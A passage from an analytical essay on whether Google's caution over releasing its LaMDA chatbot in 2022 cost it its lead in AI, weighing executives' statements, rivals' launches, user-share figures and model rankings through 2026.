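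Google's public statements at the time count somewhat against the charge that it restricted LaMDA to protect Search. Chung's post opens by describing a future in which people find information "in the same conversational way you speak to friends and family". Google would have been unlikely to advertise this to the people signing up if it had wanted to hide the threat to Search. Fear for Search may still have slowed Google down, particularly at DeepMind. But the evidence about LaMDA from before ChatGPT's release concerns safety and fairness, and nobody has produced a document from those years that gives Search as the reason for restricting it.

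## Whether caution cost Google its lead

People who say that Google lost its lead in AI through caution use "lead" in three senses, and Google could have lost one kind of lead while keeping the others. A company has a research lead if it publishes the methods that others build on, a model lead if its systems perform best, and a user lead if its product has the most users.

For caution to have cost Google its lead, Google must also have been ahead in 2022, with a chatbot that it could release and that would have won users if released earlier. Caution, rather than something else, must have prevented the earlier release. The loss must have lasted to matter much in 2026.

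### Was Google ahead in 2022?

Google had a lead in research, and OpenAI built its models on Google's transformer. Google probably led in image-generation models too, since raters preferred Imagen's pictures to those of DALL·E 2.

It is less clear whether caution cost Google its lead in chatbots. Google's published tests compared LaMDA with earlier stages of the model and with crowdworkers, but not with OpenAI's models. On Cheeky Pint in April 2026, Pichai recalled Google being "behind in terms of frontier LLM models", apparently meaning the period after ChatGPT's success. He also suggested that OpenAI could see its models' progress more clearly because it was working on programming tools with GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each new GPT model may have improved more visibly at code than at conversation, a signal Pichai thought Google might have missed.

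DeepMind had its own blind spot. A *Book review* of a biography of its co-founder Demis Hassabis says that the lab underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while. (Scaling laws describe how predictably models improve with more data and computing.)

Google lost the chance to be first in chatbots, but it had no lead in chatbot users to lose. Although billions of people used its search engine, nobody outside the company could use LaMDA freely.

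### Did Google have a chatbot it could release?

*Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) describes a writing assistant derived from LaMDA that Google gave to several authors to test. Some found it useful for research, asking for "a verb for the thing fireflies do" or for facts about Venice in 1700. It was worse at writing, producing dull sentences full of clichés. The novelist Robin Sloan found it of little use, but he said that ChatGPT was also far worse than a human as a literary assistant. ChatGPT became popular despite this weakness, so a novelist's disappointment was not much of a reason to withhold a chatbot.

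Pichai says that LaMDA wasn't ready, and he has given two estimates of the delay. In October 2025 he said that the product still had many issues and was risky to release, and that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. In April 2026 he described another world in which Google shipped its chatbot "nine months later or something like that", but he did not say nine months after what. Counting from June 2022, when Lemoine's claims became public, gives March 2023, the month Google opened Bard, while counting from ChatGPT's release gives August 2023.

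On the podcast he said that Google had no complete version of LaMDA trained with RLHF, the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and that the version he saw was "a lot more toxic". This is more informative than his remark about Google's higher bar for quality because it gives a technical reason.

But both estimates concern how long Google would have taken at its own pace and by its own standards, not how quickly it could have moved if it had wanted to. The best evidence of that speed is Bard, which Google opened to the public 111 days after ChatGPT came out. At the same speed, a project started when Pichai showed AI Test Kitchen in May 2022 would have finished at the end of August, three months before ChatGPT. It might well have taken longer, because Google could not yet have seen from ChatGPT what people wanted. Still, Google could probably have had a finished product in 2022, although it didn't.

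### Would an earlier release have won the users?

Meta, the parent company of Facebook, put two language models in front of the public before ChatGPT, and neither became a hit.

Meta AI (2022) released the weights and code for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, along with a public demo. Users had to be over 18 and acknowledge that the bot could make untrue or offensive statements. The demo opened on Friday 5 August 2022, and by Monday the bot had repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and claimed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. It also called Meta's chief executive "too creepy and manipulative", as GovTech's *How long did it take for Meta’s new chatbot to start spewing* reported.

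Meta defended the demo, according to Meyer (2022). Joelle Pineau, who ran the company's fundamental AI research, found some of the replies "painful to see" but argued that developers had to test such systems in public to make them robust. According to ACS, she said Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. GovTech reported that only 0.11% of the bot's responses were flagged as inappropriate. Even this very low rate of bad answers led to a weekend of terrible headlines, the outcome Google's executives feared, but Meta survived them easily.

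The second was Galactica, a model for scientific knowledge that Meta launched about two weeks before ChatGPT. It wrote plausible nonsense, and Meta disabled the demo after three days, though the code stayed available, according to The Conversation. OpenAI admitted in its announcement that ChatGPT also wrote plausible nonsense. Even so, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, as VentureBeat noted.

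Both systems made things up, so that doesn't explain why the tool for scientists failed and ChatGPT succeeded. Part of the difference was probably what each company promised. A general assistant that gets history wrong can still write a decent email, but a tool for scientists that makes up science fails at its main purpose. ChatGPT's extra training and its ability to help with so many tasks must have mattered too.

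Microsoft's search engine, Bing, is also evidence against the idea that being first is enough. Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to Bing in February 2023, six weeks before Google opened Bard to the public. Three and a half years later, Bing had 4.5% of the worldwide search market (Dias, 2026, *Nothing is on Fire at Google*).

If Google had opened LaMDA to everyone in the summer of 2022, without RLHF, the launch could easily have gone as badly as BlenderBot 3's. But Google would have learned months earlier that people wanted help with letters and summaries, which it could not find out through AI Test Kitchen. An earlier release would have improved Google's chances of winning users, but probably to not much better than even.

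### What happened when Google hurried

Press reports in December 2022 said ChatGPT had caused a "code red", or emergency, inside Google. Pichai later denied declaring one, according to Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI*. Google did speed up, though, and made some of the mistakes it had been trying to avoid.

Two days after Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, journalists noticed an error in an advertisement for it. Bard had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which astronomers had taken in 2004 with a telescope in Chile. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly 8% of its value that day, or about $100 billion. *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reports that by early March Pichai was facing questions from employees about Bard, and the head of the project was reassuring them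 that it was "not search". Google was now telling its staff not to judge Bard by the search-engine standard it had applied to LaMDA.

The public launch went only moderately well. The journalist Casey Newton told Pichai in an interview at the end of that month that the early reviews "were not amazing" (Newton and Roose, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*, 2023).

In February 2024 the chatbot, by then renamed Gemini, drew Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races, and Google stopped it from making pictures of people. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. The tuning was a clumsy fix for the kind of bias the Imagen team had reported in 2022. Pichai called the episode "completely unacceptable" in a memo, according to Big Technology. Later that year an AI answer in Google's search engine suggested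 eating rocks.

These failures support the view that Google had real reasons to wait, but the company survived the damage. Fortune (2025) reported that by late November 2025 Alphabet was close to a $4 trillion valuation for the first time. Speed was perhaps not the main cause of the errors, because Big Technology found that Google made fewer mistakes in 2025 while working faster.

### Was caution the cause?

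Sergey Brin, who co-founded Google with Larry Page, gave the frankest answer from inside the company in a talk at Stanford in December 2025. Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) has the transcript. Google "for sure messed up", he said, when it published the transformer paper in 2017, because it didn't take the work seriously enough and didn't invest enough in computing to scale it up. Then he added a second reason:

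> we were too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things

Brin mentioned underinvestment before fear and came back to it later in the same answer, but people tend to quote only the fear. He also said that OpenAI had a "super smart insight" in going ahead with the technology, and that it had hired people from Google, such as Ilya Sutskever.

Google's underinvestment in computing better explains why it lost its lead in models, and its fear of releasing them why it missed the lead in users. Google could have released a chatbot first and still fallen behind OpenAI's models within a year or two if it had too little computing. OpenAI would still have gotten the first users if Google had spent heavily on training but kept the results to itself.

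Google's caution and its limited spending on chips may have had the same cause. Jeff Dean has admitted that Google didn't appreciate how useful chatbots could be, and a company that sees little use in a product has little reason to buy chips for it or risk its reputation on it. If so, some of what looked like caution was a failure to see what chatbots could do. But caution did hurt Google's models indirectly. Shazeer and De Freitas left in 2021 after executives refused to release their chatbot, so Google lost two of LaMDA's leading researchers just before the race began.

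Brin doesn't think rushing is always right. Later in the talk, a student asked what mindset would help young entrepreneurs avoid past mistakes, and he gave the example of Google Glass, the company's smart glasses. He said he had tried to sell them before they were cheap or polished enough.

### Did the loss last?

Google has regained a lot of ground with users, but ChatGPT still leads. Google and OpenAI prefer different measures, so the figures below are not exactly comparable.

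| Date | ChatGPT users | Gemini app users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 100 million a month (estimate) | Not yet launched | VentureBeat |
| Late 2023 | 100 million a week | | VentureBeat |
| May 2025 | | About 400 million a month | 林 |
| Late 2025 | 800 million | | Big Technology |
| February 2026 | | 750 million a month | 林 |
| June 2026 | 1 billion a month | | 林 |
| July 2026 | 1 billion a week | Over 950 million a month | 林 |
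| August 2026 | | 1 billion a month | 林 |

Gemini reached a billion monthly users only about ten weeks after ChatGPT, which makes the race look closer than it is. The monthly figure includes people who opened Gemini only once that month, whereas ChatGPT had a billion weekly users. In October 2026, ChatGPT had 55.7% of visits to generative AI websites and Gemini had 24.2%, up from 13.6% a year earlier but down from a peak of about 27.8% in May. Most of these numbers come from *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report.

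Counts of web visits leave out mobile apps, so they miss much of Gemini's use on Android phones. Gemini does better on other measures. In a panel of American users, its share of the prompts typed into AI assistants rose from 17% in January to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%, according to figures that Dias cites. Unlike most latecomers, Google can offer Gemini through Android, Chrome and Search. Gemini still trails despite this, which is decent evidence that OpenAI gained a lasting advantage by going first.

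The model lead has changed hands much more often. Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, then fell behind new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led one widely used index by four points. Google then missed its June release date for the next flagship model because internal tests showed that the model lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding.

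On 5 August Google reorganized its AI division. Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and became its chair. Dean left to start a company. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).

Google recovered quickly in the autumn. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, put the first Gemini 4 model level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 30 September. The Gemini model scored 53 on the firm's index, 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four weeks later the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked its successor first. By 18 November newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI had passed it, and the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Google's latest model third. On Arena,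 a site where people compare models' answers, Gemini 4 models held the top three places for text on 22 November, but Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves (杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*).

Google cannot have permanently lost its lead in 2022, because a lead lasts only a few weeks at a time. Its trouble in the summer of 2026 also had little to do with withholding models. Dias blames a shortage of computing power, which Google was also renting to Anthropic, and disputes over who got it.

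### How outsiders judge the caution

Critics treat the delay as a business failure. TBPN Digest (2026), summarising an interview with Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, concludes that Google lost "the first-mover moment" because of it. According to the same summary, Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that the public had tolerated hallucinations far better than Google assumed. Google had misjudged people more than technology, and could have discovered this with a larger trial. Dias, who has worked in search for 20 years, argues that Google still lacks the nerve to build anything that would make its search engine unnecessary.

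Google's search revenue grew by 15% in the third quarter of 2025 and by 17% in the second quarter of 2026, when it reached $63.3 billion. If the delay was a failure, it was in not gaining a new market, since Google has so far kept the search market.

Google's best-known defender is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left the company in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He called Google a "proper steward" of the technology, according to Fortune (2023), and wrote on Twitter that it had "acted very responsibly", as DW reported. He had worked there for a decade, so he was hardly neutral, but he had just given up his job to criticize the field and could easily have criticized Google too. Sloan, who had found Google's writing tool disappointing, also respected the company's refusal to hurry.

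Hinton was praising Google's conduct, and his praise can be fair even if that conduct achieved very little. Four weeks before ChatGPT's release, Ghahramani told O'Brien in an interview that Google should not let people mass-produce AI content without controls, and that it would not be "responsible for us to be the people driving that". OpenAI then drove it instead, so Google's restraint had delayed it by a few months at most.

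Mallaby (2026) concludes in *The Infinity Machine* that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months after the release, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". According to the *Book review* that quotes both passages, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic, which had already built a similar chatbot, was about to release it. If so, at least two companies were holding back chatbots in 2022, and a release by one rival was enough to make their restraint pointless.

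Mallaby leans towards thinking that the race was inevitable. His reviewer is not convinced, and points out that countries far more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed on nuclear treaties. The history of LaMDA doesn't settle that disagreement, because Google restrained only itself, which doesn't show whether the leading companies would have waited if they had all agreed to.
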